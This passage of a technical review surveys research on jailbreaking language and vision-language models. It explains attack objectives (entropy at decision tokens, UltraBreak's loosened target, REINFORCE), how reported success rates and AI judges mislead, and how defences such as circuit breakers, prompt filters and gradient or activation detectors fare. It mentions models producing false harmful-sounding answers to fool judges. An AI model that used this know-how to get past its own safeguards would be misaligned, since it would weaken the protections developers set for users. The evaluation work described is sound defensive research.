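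Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether image attacks transfer between models, using more than 40 of them. Their attack maximised the probability of chosen harmful responses, so it was a target-string attack. The images did not work on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. This was true whether the target responses were formulaic ones beginning with "Sure" or a large and varied set. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

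There was some transfer between near-copies of a model. In one test, the image was tried on three models that had started from the same weights as the attacked model but received extra training data. It raised their average score for harmful and helpful responses from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer disappeared if training had started with the connecting network alone, which suggests that the way image information enters the language model strongly affects transfer.

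Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the optimiser too much freedom. The number of possible 512 by 512 colour images has about 1.9 million digits, while the number of possible 20-token suffixes has only about a hundred. The optimiser can therefore find an image that exploits peculiarities of the models it was optimised against, whether there is one or eight. They suggest that reliable transfer might require constraints on the image.

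Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why some earlier reports of transfer may have been wrong. In 2024, Niu and colleagues claimed that their image jailbreaks worked on other models, but they counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same model one of the published example prompts without an image, it wrote nearly the same harmful answer.

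### Raising entropy at decision tokens

The captioning attack from He and colleagues has no target text. The model first describes the unaltered photograph, and the program measures the entropy at each token of that caption. It selects the fifth of positions with the highest entropy, S, and makes small changes to the pixels to raise the average entropy there:

choose the image to maximise (1/|S|) × Σ Hₜ, summed over the positions t in S

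Hₜ is the same quantity as in the first-token objective for text, measured at position t. The reasoning is that a caption could continue in several ways at these positions, whereas most other tokens are almost determined by what came before.

The evidence that these positions matter most is mixed. With this attack, raising entropy only at the selected fifth of positions made about 5 percentage points more of the captions harmful than raising it at every position. For MIE, an older attack that also raises entropy inside the model's layers, the difference was 5 to 27 points. He and colleagues also attacked one tenth of the positions at a time. They say the harmful rate falls rapidly after the top tenth, but they report rates of about 19% to 24% for that tenth and 20% to 25% for the middle of the ranking. The judge was also imprecise, since human annotators considered about a quarter of the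 captions it marked unsafe to be safe.

In a later paper, *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, much the same group (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to refusal. They argue that whether a model refuses depends on a few high-entropy tokens, and that tokens leading away from refusal already have substantial probability at those positions. Their attack raises the entropy at these positions and keeps the other positions stable.

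According to *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (2026), refusals usually begin with the token "I", whereas unsafe answers often begin with another token, such as "To". Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.50 as the first token of its response and "To" a probability of 0.40. A small change to the image could make "To" more likely than "I", and the model would then continue in its own words. If "I" had a probability of 0.999, the image would have to change the model's prediction far more.

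Stabilising the other positions matters because raising entropy throughout a response can make it incoherent or irrelevant. The attack can also act on a decision after the first token, for example if the model restates the request before declining it.

Like the first-token objective, this attack's objective does not measure harm. In the example, the entropy would be the same if "I" had probability 0.46 and "To" had 0.44, or the reverse, so the attack could bring the model close to dropping a refusal under greedy decoding but leave the refusal in place. Sampling would help, but a model that starts with "To" 40% of the time may already answer fairly often without any attack. The alternatives at an uncertain token may also be different ways of refusing, such as "Sorry" instead of "I".

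Ranking positions by entropy has another weakness on models with strong refusal training. If such a model is almost certain of its first refusing token, that position has low entropy, so the ranking would skip the token that determines whether the model refuses. The argument for ranking by entropy is therefore weaker when the model refuses confidently.

Other attacks also seem to raise uncertainty. In *Furina*, Wu and colleagues tested AmpleGCG, a suffix-based attack, and found that the success rate rose from 8% to 24% while the average entropy per token rose from 0.289 to 0.306. They saw the same pattern with altered images. But the increase in entropy is small and could be a side effect.

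### UltraBreak and the loosened target

UltraBreak, the attack by Cui and colleagues, keeps a target text but does not insist on its exact words. For each position, it computes the average embedding of the tokens the model might write, weighted by their probabilities, and compares its direction with that of the target:

μₜ = Σᵥ P(v) × e(v), summed over all tokens v

loss at position t = 1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)

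Here e(v) is the embedding of token v, eₜ is the target embedding, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the target token "Sure" has the embedding (1, 0), "Certainly" has (0.8, 0.6), and "Sorry" has (−1, 0). If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1, an ordinary target-string loss is 2.30 however the remaining probability is divided. The new loss is 0.20 if "Certainly" has a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.1, but about 2.00 if those probabilities are swapped. The new loss is therefore low when the model agrees in different words, provided that tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

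In the full method, the target at each position mixes the current target token with later ones, giving more weight to those closest to what the model is about to write. This accommodates answers that reach the same words sooner. If the mixture is too broad, the search drifts towards irrelevant responses that are easy to produce.

UltraBreak also restricts the image. It randomly rotates, resizes and moves the image during the search, so a pattern has to work in many positions. It also keeps pixel values away from extremes and penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Under these constraints, patterns resembling letters appear in the image.

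Cui and colleagues built the image on one open model, Qwen2-VL, and tested it on five others. On AdvBench, the image succeeded on 52% of requests on average, compared with 6% without an attack. On SafeBench, another set of harmful requests, the average rose from 41% to 71%. On three small commercial models, it rose from 20% to 32%, but the researchers left the most harmful requests out of those tests.

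### What explains the transfer

Published evidence suggests that the constraints on the image account for at least as much of the improvement as the looser target, and that loosening the target's wording is not enough by itself. Cui and colleagues removed parts of UltraBreak in turn and tested each reduced version on Qwen2-VL and four of the other models.

| Version of the attack | Qwen2-VL, SafeBench | Other models, SafeBench | Qwen2-VL, AdvBench | Other models, AdvBench |
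|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimised image | 16% | 41% | 10% | 25% |
| Looser target, unconstrained image | 90% | 52% | 63% | 30% |
| Exact target, constrained image | 72% | 56% | 58% | 40% |
| Looser target, constrained image | 82% | 72% | 73% | 58% |

Removing the image constraints lowered the success rate on other models by 20 points on SafeBench and 28 on AdvBench. Restoring the exact target lowered it by 16 and 17 points, respectively. On SafeBench, the looser target with an unconstrained image did better than the full attack against Qwen2-VL, but its success rate was much lower on other models, as Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation would predict.

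The benefit of the looser target also depended on how the attack weighted the target tokens. Without the adaptive weights, the looser target averaged 57.5% on the other models on SafeBench, compared with 55.8% for the exact target. On AdvBench the averages are 41.8% and 40.2%, but two entries behind the 41.8% average are identical to SafeBench results and appear to be copying errors. Cui and colleagues argue that the looser target makes the loss smoother and so easier to optimise within the constraints. This differs from the benefit of letting the model choose its own answer, which UltraBreak never does because its target is still a compliant opening.

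One of the test models, LLaVA, distorts the averages. Its success rate on AdvBench was 21% without an attack, 91% in the test without an optimised image, and 93% with the full attack. The jump from 21% to 91% probably comes from the prompt, because UltraBreak asks for a list of steps and tells the model how to begin. The optimised image added only two points. Without LLaVA, the AdvBench averages for other models are 4%, 13%, 24% and 46%, in the order of the table. The image therefore matters on the remaining three models, and the two changes work much better together than separately.

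Comparisons with older attacks provide less evidence about the target's effect. When Cui and colleagues ran the method from Qi, Huang and colleagues, it succeeded on only 1% of SafeBench requests on the model used to build the image, so this test could hardly measure transfer. Another target-string attack, UMK, reached 98% on that model but averaged 20% on the others, below the 41% those models averaged without an attack. UMK optimises a text suffix together with the image and lacks UltraBreak's image constraints, so the two attacks' results could differ for several reasons.

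The choice of models could also explain part of the disagreement with Schaeffer and colleagues, who mainly used an experimental family of models built to compare training choices. Vision-language models often learn to read text in pictures, and Cui and colleagues think this is why the letter-like patterns work across models. Models with less training in reading text might not respond to the patterns. Images generally transferred better from larger models and to smaller ones, and worse when the researchers built them on LLaVA.

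Other researchers have reported that attacks made by changing images can transfer between models. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, matched images to the subject of each request, combined several images, and chose ones whose loss barely changed when the images were altered slightly. They report success rates of up to 60% on commercial models, and found that the image with the lowest loss was not always the most effective.

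The case for removing the target depends on whether different models have the same decision tokens. He and colleagues looked at the 15 words in Qwen's captions that their attack changed most often, and found that the corresponding words in two other models changed at least 70% of the time. Images built on one model made 14% to 21% of captions harmful on the others, compared with 6% to 11% for MIE. But MIE has no target text either, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing one. The attack also constrains the image by limiting how much each pixel can change. To isolate the effect of the target, researchers would need to run attacks with an exact target, a looser target and no target under the same image constraints, on the same pairs of models.

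## What the reported success rates measure

Zhu and colleagues report a 16% success rate for GCG on Llama 3, while Zhou and colleagues report 59%. The rates differ partly because the two teams used different judges and requests. Four runs of GCG on the 8-billion-parameter version show how much such choices matter. One comes from Geisler and colleagues' paper on REINFORCE, and the other three from *NonTextual Target Attack*, in which Huang, Hu and colleagues compare GCG with their own untargeted attack.

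| Paper | Requests | Length of search | ASR, HarmBench judge | ASR, GPTFuzzer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geisler and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | 500 rounds | 35% | not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 from HarmBench | 100 rounds | 40% | 22% |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | 100 rounds | 24% | 39% |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GCG's default settings | 41% | 51% |

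Which set of requests appears harder for GCG depends on the judge. The HarmBench judge sees both the request and the response, whereas GPTFuzzer, a classifier, sees only the response. After 100 rounds, GCG had a higher success rate on HarmBench requests than on AdvBench requests according to the HarmBench judge, but a lower one according to GPTFuzzer.

The last two rows use the same judges and the same kind of requests, but GCG's success rate rose from 24% to 41% with its default settings. Huang and colleagues also gave GCG a much smaller batch size in the 100-round runs. If batch size means the number of altered prompts tested per round, as in the original description of GCG, those runs tested less than 1% as many prompts as the runs by Geisler and colleagues. A new attack will look stronger when compared with a baseline that tested so few prompts.

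The similar rates in the first two rows, 35% and 40%, come from experiments that differed in several ways. Geisler and colleagues left out requests that come with added context and judged the greedy response, whereas Huang and colleagues included such requests and used decoding settings meant for sampling. With only 100 requests, a measured rate of 40% is also compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 50%.

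### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an ASR as an estimate of a probability, and argues that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities. One of its examples is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which GCG scored 31% and a method that changes only the decoding settings scored 89%. GCG's rate came from one response per request. For the other method, the researchers sampled 392 responses per request, used a classifier to pick the most promising one, and judged only that one. With that many samples, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would almost always count as a success. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better.

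The comparison in *NonTextual Target Attack* (NTA) may have a similar flaw. NTA uses a scoring model's gradient to guide its changes to the suffix. It also collects a new response in every round and stops when the scoring model rates one as unsafe, so it has up to 100 chances per request. Huang and colleagues say they measured the other attacks' success rates after 100 rounds, which suggests a single check at the end.

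Decoding settings affect the success rate much more when an attack gets many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sampled 49 responses per request from Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more randomness gave more requests a small chance of success.

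The requests may not be harmful, in which case a high success rate is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. The same paper examined 160 requests from a large evaluation, all meant to break the rules of major AI providers. Without any attack, models answered between 31% and 52% of them. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any rule. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered.

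### How judge errors change a rate

Suppose two experiments use the same requests and one response each. The judge's mistakes can still change the result:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. If an attack never works but the judge has an FPR of 30%, the expected ASR is 30%.

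*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair, because the balance between false positives and false negatives can differ from model to model. It can also differ between attacks, for instance if one attack's suffixes produce more garbled text that the judge misclassifies.

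Such errors can change which model appears more vulnerable. The paper cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36%, respectively, according to ChatGPT.

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, found an even larger effect for I-GCG, a later version of GCG. They changed only the language model that followed the judging instructions, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%.

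### Compliance and useful content

Judges disagree partly about what should count as a success. The HarmBench judge accepts any clear attempt to comply. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), also tries to measure whether the content would help someone. The "empty jailbreaks" in the title are responses that comply but contain nothing useful.

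In the version of StrongREJECT that Davis and colleagues describe, a language model uses a rubric to score whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. If a model agrees to give instructions but writes only that the user should gather the materials and follow each step carefully, a judge that checks only for refusals would count the response as a success. StrongREJECT should give it a low score because it is vague.

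A judge that only reads the response can't test whether its instructions work, so it may count a convincing but wrong answer as a success. Earlier studies reviewed in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that many apparent jailbreaks contained instructions that were invented or useless in practice. Some models also produce deliberately false answers that sound harmful enough to fool a judge.

The rubric's scores also depend on the model that applies it. When Davis and colleagues tested it with their three judging models, the scores for refusals were off by about 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models often scored refusals above zero. The original rubric doesn't define a threshold for counting a response as a success, so Davis and colleagues chose 0.5. A different threshold could give a different success rate for the same responses.

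One proposed method works backward from the response. A language model is given only the response and writes the request that its content would answer. A second step checks whether this reconstruction matches the original request, using similar requests as decoys. With this method, the spread in I-GCG's success rate across the three judging models fell from 82 percentage points to 12. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses harmful answers that reveal too little about the request.

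### Text that fools the scoring model

All jailbreak research depends on judges, but an attack guided by a scoring model can also exploit that model's mistakes, as Jones and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues found with toxicity classifiers. If the attacked model firmly refuses to write harmful text but readily writes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, the attack can raise its score more easily by finding the harmless text than by eliciting harmful text.

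Trivial responses can fool a language model that acts as a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that grade the correctness of answers rather than their harmfulness. GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35% of responses that consisted only of punctuation.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides more direct evidence from jailbreaks. It tested four open models on 100 HarmBench requests, using GCG, its REINFORCE version, two gradient-free attacks and plain repeated requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that StrongREJECT rated above 0.5. They counted a response as harmful if it at least partly complied, even if its content was inaccurate.

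By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these responses were harmful, which is 22%. The text gives 78%, but it also reports that more harmful labels were rarer, which fits 22%. That figure is far below the 54% to 59% agreement with StrongREJECT that Beyer and colleagues found in their own check. Part of the difference may come from Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and so has many chances to trigger a false positive. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

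They then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right as little as 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and up to 58% on Gemma 27B. Another judge, JailJudge, had a 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one when the responses came from ordinary GCG on Llama 3.1. With the REINFORCE version, the chance fell to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. This drop would be expected if optimising against a judge produces misleading text, but results for one judge on one model are weak evidence.

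The audit probably makes judges look worse than they are on a typical set of responses. It included only responses that StrongREJECT had already accepted as jailbreaks, which left out the easy refusals. In a test reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 responses to AdvBench requests, about half of them jailbreaks, and several open judges agreed with the majority label around 80% of the time. That result is compatible with the audit, which tested judges on harder cases. An attack guided by a classifier also tends to select hard cases, because it keeps whatever the classifier accepts.

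Repeating an experiment does not expose these errors, because a judge that makes the same mistakes every time also gives stable results. *LatentBreak* (2025), for example, called the HarmBench judge reliable because its success rates barely changed across three random seeds.

### Checking with a different judge

Using a different judge for the final verdict removes only the mistakes that are specific to the scoring model. Suppose the scoring model classifies 100 responses as harmful, but only 60 of them are. If the judge classifies those 60 correctly and misclassifies 10% of the other 40 as harmful, the measured success rate is 64%. If it shares most of the scoring model's mistakes and misclassifies 70% of the 40, the measured rate is 88%.

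The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judges share many mistakes. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong.

Huang and colleagues measured NTA's success rate with several judges. NTA's search uses GPTFuzzer as its default scoring model, so a success rate measured by GPTFuzzer is not independent. The search did not use the HarmBench judge or the three commercial models that also served as judges. The table gives the results on AdvBench requests to Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the highest rate among the seven other attacks they tested, some of which use no gradients.

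| Judge | NTA | GCG | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 24% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 44% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 52% |

Huang and colleagues take these results as confirmation that NTA elicits unsafe responses and does not just overfit to its scoring model. Under all four judges, NTA succeeded on more than half of the requests and outperformed every other attack. But its lead over the next-best attack shrinks from 31 points to 12 with Claude as the judge, and to 4 with GPT-4o and Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 100 requests.

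GCG's success rate was much higher when judged by GPT-4o and Gemini than by the HarmBench classifier, so the commercial models were not simply stricter. NTA's lower rates under the commercial models could mean that some of its responses exploit mistakes that GPTFuzzer and the HarmBench classifier share. They could also reflect different standards, since a rate of 97% has almost no room to rise. The commercial models graded responses from 1 to 5, but the paper doesn't state which grades counted as a success or report human labels that could show which judge was most accurate.

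In another test, Huang and colleagues replaced GPTFuzzer with three other safety classifiers during the search. On Llama 3, the success rate stayed at 97% or 98% according to the HarmBench judge and between 95% and 97% according to GPTFuzzer. The success rate according to GPTFuzzer was no higher when GPTFuzzer had guided the search. This is good evidence against overfitting to GPTFuzzer in particular, but it can't rule out mistakes that safety classifiers share.

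A different judge also needs the right input. GPTFuzzer doesn't receive the request, so it can't assess whether a harmful response is relevant. According to Huang and colleagues, the HarmBench judge was given the "adversarial prompt" along with the response. If that prompt included the suffix, the judge may have compared the response with the altered request. Geisler and colleagues avoided this by giving the judge the original request without the suffix.

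Human labels for a sample of successes would be a stronger check, as long as the sample comes from the attack and model in question. The audit also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response has a 55% chance of being harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, at least one of three will be harmful about 91% of the time.

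### Transfer to other models

Outsiders can use a gradient-based attack on a closed model only by optimising prompts on other models. Huang and colleagues tried NTA's prompts on three larger models, with one query per request.

| Model | NTA, GPTFuzzer judge | NTA, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 26% |
| Grok-3 | 20% | 21% |

These rates are much lower than those on the models that NTA optimised against, but higher than those of the other suffix attacks in the test. GCG reached no more than 19% on Llama 3 70B and 18% on DeepSeek-R1. The comparison gives no success rates for unaltered requests, so it doesn't show how often the larger models would have answered them without an attack. The two judges also gave very different rates for one of the other attacks, AdvPrompter, which scored 15% on Llama 3 70B with GPTFuzzer and 0% with the HarmBench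 judge.

Grok-3 is the only closed model here. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 70B have public weights, so an attacker with enough hardware could optimise against them directly. For a closed model, a transfer rate of about 20% estimates what an outsider might achieve with one try per request. It doesn't measure how well the model would resist an attack that used the model's own gradients. The developer could run that test, and the results on open models suggest that the success rate could be much higher.

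### The age of the tested models

The published results mostly concern small models from 2023 to 2025. Geisler and colleagues attacked only models from 2023 or 2024. The newest model in Beyer and colleagues' main experiments was Gemma 3, from March 2025. Huang and colleagues optimised against Vicuna 1.5, Llama 3, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3, which came out in April 2025. None of the models that these three teams attacked with gradients had more than 8 billion parameters.

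None of the three papers reports results for an open-weight model released in 2026. Davis and colleagues used open models from that year, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, only as judges. A 97% success rate on Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, is weak evidence about current models, which are often much larger and may have had different safety training.

### A checklist for reading a success rate

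- Which requests did the researchers use, how many were there, and how many did the model answer without an attack?
- How many responses did each attack get per request, and did a classifier choose among them?
- Did the competing attacks get a similar amount of computation, or at least their usual settings?
- Which judge decided what counted as a success, and did it see the original request?
- Did that judge, or one likely to make the same mistakes, also guide the attack?
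- Did people check a sample of the successes for this particular attack and model?
- When did the tested models come out, and did the attack have access to their weights?

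## Untargeted objectives against defended models

Most attacks described so far were used on models with only ordinary refusal training. Developers can add further defences, which they often test with an attack that tries to make the model begin its answer with fixed wording. If the attack fails, the defence may have made unsafe answers rare, or it may only have made that wording a poor target.

Suppose developers train a model to return to a refusal after "Sure, here is", so that only 2% of responses with this opening are unsafe. Half of the responses with other compliant openings are still unsafe. One prompt produces "Sure, here is" 90% of the time, and another produces a different compliant opening 60% of the time. The model otherwise refuses, so 1.8% of responses to the first prompt and 30% of responses to the second are unsafe. An attack that targets "Sure, here is" would keep the first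 prompt, and the defence would seem to work almost perfectly.

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. Some defences stopped the standard attacks by leaving them without a useful loss or gradient, but altered images could still fool the classifier. In 2020, Tramer and colleagues argued that testers should design adaptive attacks for each defence and use a consistent objective. Geisler and colleagues point out that attackers usually don't adapt the affirmative opening even to the model, let alone to its defence. Adaptive attacks have defeated a number of published defences.

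An untargeted objective adapts to some defences automatically. If training changes how a model words its unsafe answers, an attack that rates the model's own responses can adjust to the new wording. The attack doesn't automatically adapt to a separate filter that reads the prompt, because the filter isn't part of the objective.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the activations behind harmful output. Developers train the model so that its activations on examples of harmful text no longer resemble the original model's, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same. The defence is meant to work however a harmful answer begins, because it acts on the internal state that produces the answer rather than on particular words.

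Geisler and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with and without this defence, using GCG with several objectives. REINFORCE here means their expected-harm objective, which starts from a seed response.

| Objective | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative opening | 35% | 2% |
| Opening chosen by AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE, affirmative opening as seed | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE, earlier harmful response as seed | not reported | 50% of a selected subset |

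Circuit breakers reduced jailbreaks, but by less than tests with the standard affirmative opening suggested. Against the defended model, the attack succeeded on only 4 of 200 requests when it aimed for that opening, and on 46 when it used the REINFORCE objective. The defence cut the success rate by 94% for the attack that aimed for the affirmative opening, and by 68% for REINFORCE with the same opening as its seed.

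The paper's abstract describes a rise in attack success rate from 2% to 50%, but the two rates cover different sets of requests. For the 50% figure, Geisler and colleagues seeded each attack on the defended model with the most harmful response they had obtained from the undefended model for the same request. They could do this only for requests where the earlier attack had worked, so they left out the harder ones. If the subset contained all 146 requests on which REINFORCE had succeeded, 50% would be 73 requests. That is about 37% of the original 200, assuming the attack would fail on all the others.

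The better seed also supplies a complete harmful answer in advance, which makes the attack more targeted at the start, so the gain doesn't come only from leaving the wording open. An attacker would also need access to the undefended model, which is realistic when a developer adds the defence to a model with public weights.

The defended model often began to stutter late in its responses, possibly because its training disrupts the activations that produce harmful answers. Whether such a response is useful to an attacker depends on the text before the stuttering. The same judge guided the REINFORCE attack and scored its results, so some successes may be judge errors.

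### Refusing after a compliant start

Another defence addresses the weakness Qi and colleagues found in the first few tokens of a response. Developers show the model the beginning of a harmful answer and train it to refuse from that point. This undermines target-string attacks, which work because a compliant opening usually leads to an unsafe answer.

Beyer and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 7B that had this training and a version of Llama 3 8B that had circuit breakers. They compared GCG's affirmative-opening objective with their entropy objective, which makes the model less certain of its first token. The table gives the results after 250 rounds on 100 requests.

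| Defended model | Responses per request | Affirmative opening | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained to refuse after a compliant start | 1 | 4% | 1% |
| Llama 2, trained to refuse after a compliant start | 50 | 52% | 55% |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 50 | 11% | 7% |

Beyer and colleagues were surprised that the entropy objective worked on the Llama 2 model. They suggest that training covered only one class of compliant openings, taken from a version of the model fine-tuned to give harmful answers, while the entropy objective produced a wider range of openings. This may be true, but the table offers little evidence for it. The attack that aims for the standard compliant opening did almost as well, and the gap of three requests could easily be due to chance. If narrow training data were the main weakness, that attack should have done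 much worse, because its target was familiar from training.

Sampling more responses made a far larger difference. The affirmative opening's success rate rose from 4% with one response per request to 52% with 50. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a 1.5% chance of a harmful answer per response would produce the higher rate. The defence therefore makes harmful answers uncommon, but repeated attempts still often produce one. Testing only one response per request would miss this, whichever objective the attack used.

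Circuit breakers held up much better under sampling, and the entropy objective did worse against them than the affirmative opening. The gap was only four requests at 50 samples, but it was also four requests after five rounds, when the entropy objective succeeded on 3% and the affirmative opening on 7%. Leaving the wording free is therefore not always an advantage. A likely reason is that the entropy objective changes only how a response starts, whereas circuit breakers respond to harmful content wherever it appears, so a response that avoids a refusal can still break down later.

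The REINFORCE attack, by contrast, rates whole responses and can keep a harmful one as a target. This may explain why it outperformed the affirmative opening while the entropy objective did not. But the two experiments can't be compared directly, because they used different judges and different numbers of requests.

### Screening or changing the prompt

Some defences leave the model alone and act on the prompt before the model receives it. A perplexity filter blocks prompts that don't look like ordinary text. It uses a language model to measure how predictable the n tokens x₁ to xₙ of a prompt are:

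perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of 0.001. Suffixes made of unrelated word fragments tend to have a high perplexity, so a perplexity filter can catch them whatever the request is about. It can also block harmless prompts that contain unusual text, such as code or a rare language.

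SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. An optimised suffix may depend on exact tokens, so small changes can break it, while a reader would still understand the request. If the model's behaviour differs between the copies, the prompt is probably an attack. Paraphrasing uses a language model to rewrite the whole prompt, which preserves the meaning but replaces most of the wording.

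Huang and colleagues tested all three defences against their NonTextual Target Attack on Llama 3 8B. According to the HarmBench judge, the attack succeeded on 97% of AdvBench requests without a defence. The perplexity filter left that rate unchanged, while SmoothLLM lowered it to 79% and paraphrasing to 61%.

The SmoothLLM result comes from a weak version of the defence. Huang and colleagues changed only 1% of the prompt, or about four characters in a 400-character prompt. They made five altered copies but passed only the last one to the model, so they didn't compare behaviour across copies. A stronger version might have stopped more attacks, at the risk of garbling harmless prompts. The published comparison gives attack success rates but not how many harmless requests each defence blocked or distorted.

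These results don't show that the untargeted objective itself helps an attack get past the defences. All three defences act on the form of the prompt and don't depend on how the response begins. An attack that optimizes for a fixed response opening could also produce a prompt that reads like ordinary text. Isolating the objective's effect would require comparing two attacks that search for prompts in the same way but use different objectives.

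### Detection from gradients

A detector gives each prompt a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts, which may then be refused. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

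GradSafe uses a gradient to detect unsafe requests. It pairs the prompt with the word "Sure" as the response and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. It then compares the direction of this gradient, g(x), with the average direction for known unsafe prompts:

score(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

Suppose the average direction is (1, 0). A prompt with a gradient of (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.95, and one with (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.24. A developer can calculate the score without generating any text, and so can block a prompt before the model answers.

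Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe on 537 conversations in which people had spread a harmful request over several messages. The detector scored three user messages at a time and kept the highest score. Its AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from a language model, but 0.76 when they came from real users of a chatbot. The same threshold flagged 9% of the artificial harmless conversations and 91% of the real ones.

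Some of those alarms may have been justified, because the researchers deliberately left jailbreak templates in the sample of real conversations. Even so, the best setting, which scored each message separately, caught only 51% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The method also worked poorly on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, where the AUC never exceeded 0.60.

Automated attacks that approach a harmful subject gradually were even harder to detect. The AUC for single messages fell to 0.50, and with three messages at a time the detector scored successful attacks lower than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this partly to the harmful content appearing in the model's responses, which the detector is not given.

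They did not test optimised suffixes, either targeted or untargeted. This omission matters especially for GradSafe because it always uses "Sure" as the response. Its score could change for a prompt that leads to an unsafe answer with another opening, but their experiments don't show whether it does.

### Detection from internal states

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a detector called MTK. At every layer of the model, MTK ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank.

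For a harmless prompt, the ranks over four layers might be 1, 2, 1 and 1. For a jailbreak, they might be 3, 60, 25 and 2, because the model represents it much like a harmful request in the middle layers and more like a harmless one near the end. A separate program learns which sequences of ranks are normal for harmless prompts and flags unusual ones, without needing examples of jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. The table compares MTK with four other detectors.

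| Detector | What it measures | GCG prompts caught | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Nearest reference prompts at every layer | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect | Activation along a refusal direction | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| GradSafe | Direction of the gradient for "Sure" | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| Gradient Cuff | Size of a gradient linked to refusal | 90% | 5% | 12% |
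| SelfDefend | Another language model's view of the prompt | 99% | 4% | 55% |

Part of MTK's advantage on harmless prompts that contain alarming words may come from its reference set, where such prompts make up a quarter of the harmless examples. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data usually reduced their false alarms, but most of those detectors then caught fewer attacks.

The choice of harmless prompts seems to matter here too. In the paper's main comparison, Gradient Cuff had an AUC of 0.57 for GCG prompts on Llama 2. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with 5% false alarms has an AUC of at least 0.85. The two tests used different harmless prompts, which may explain the gap.

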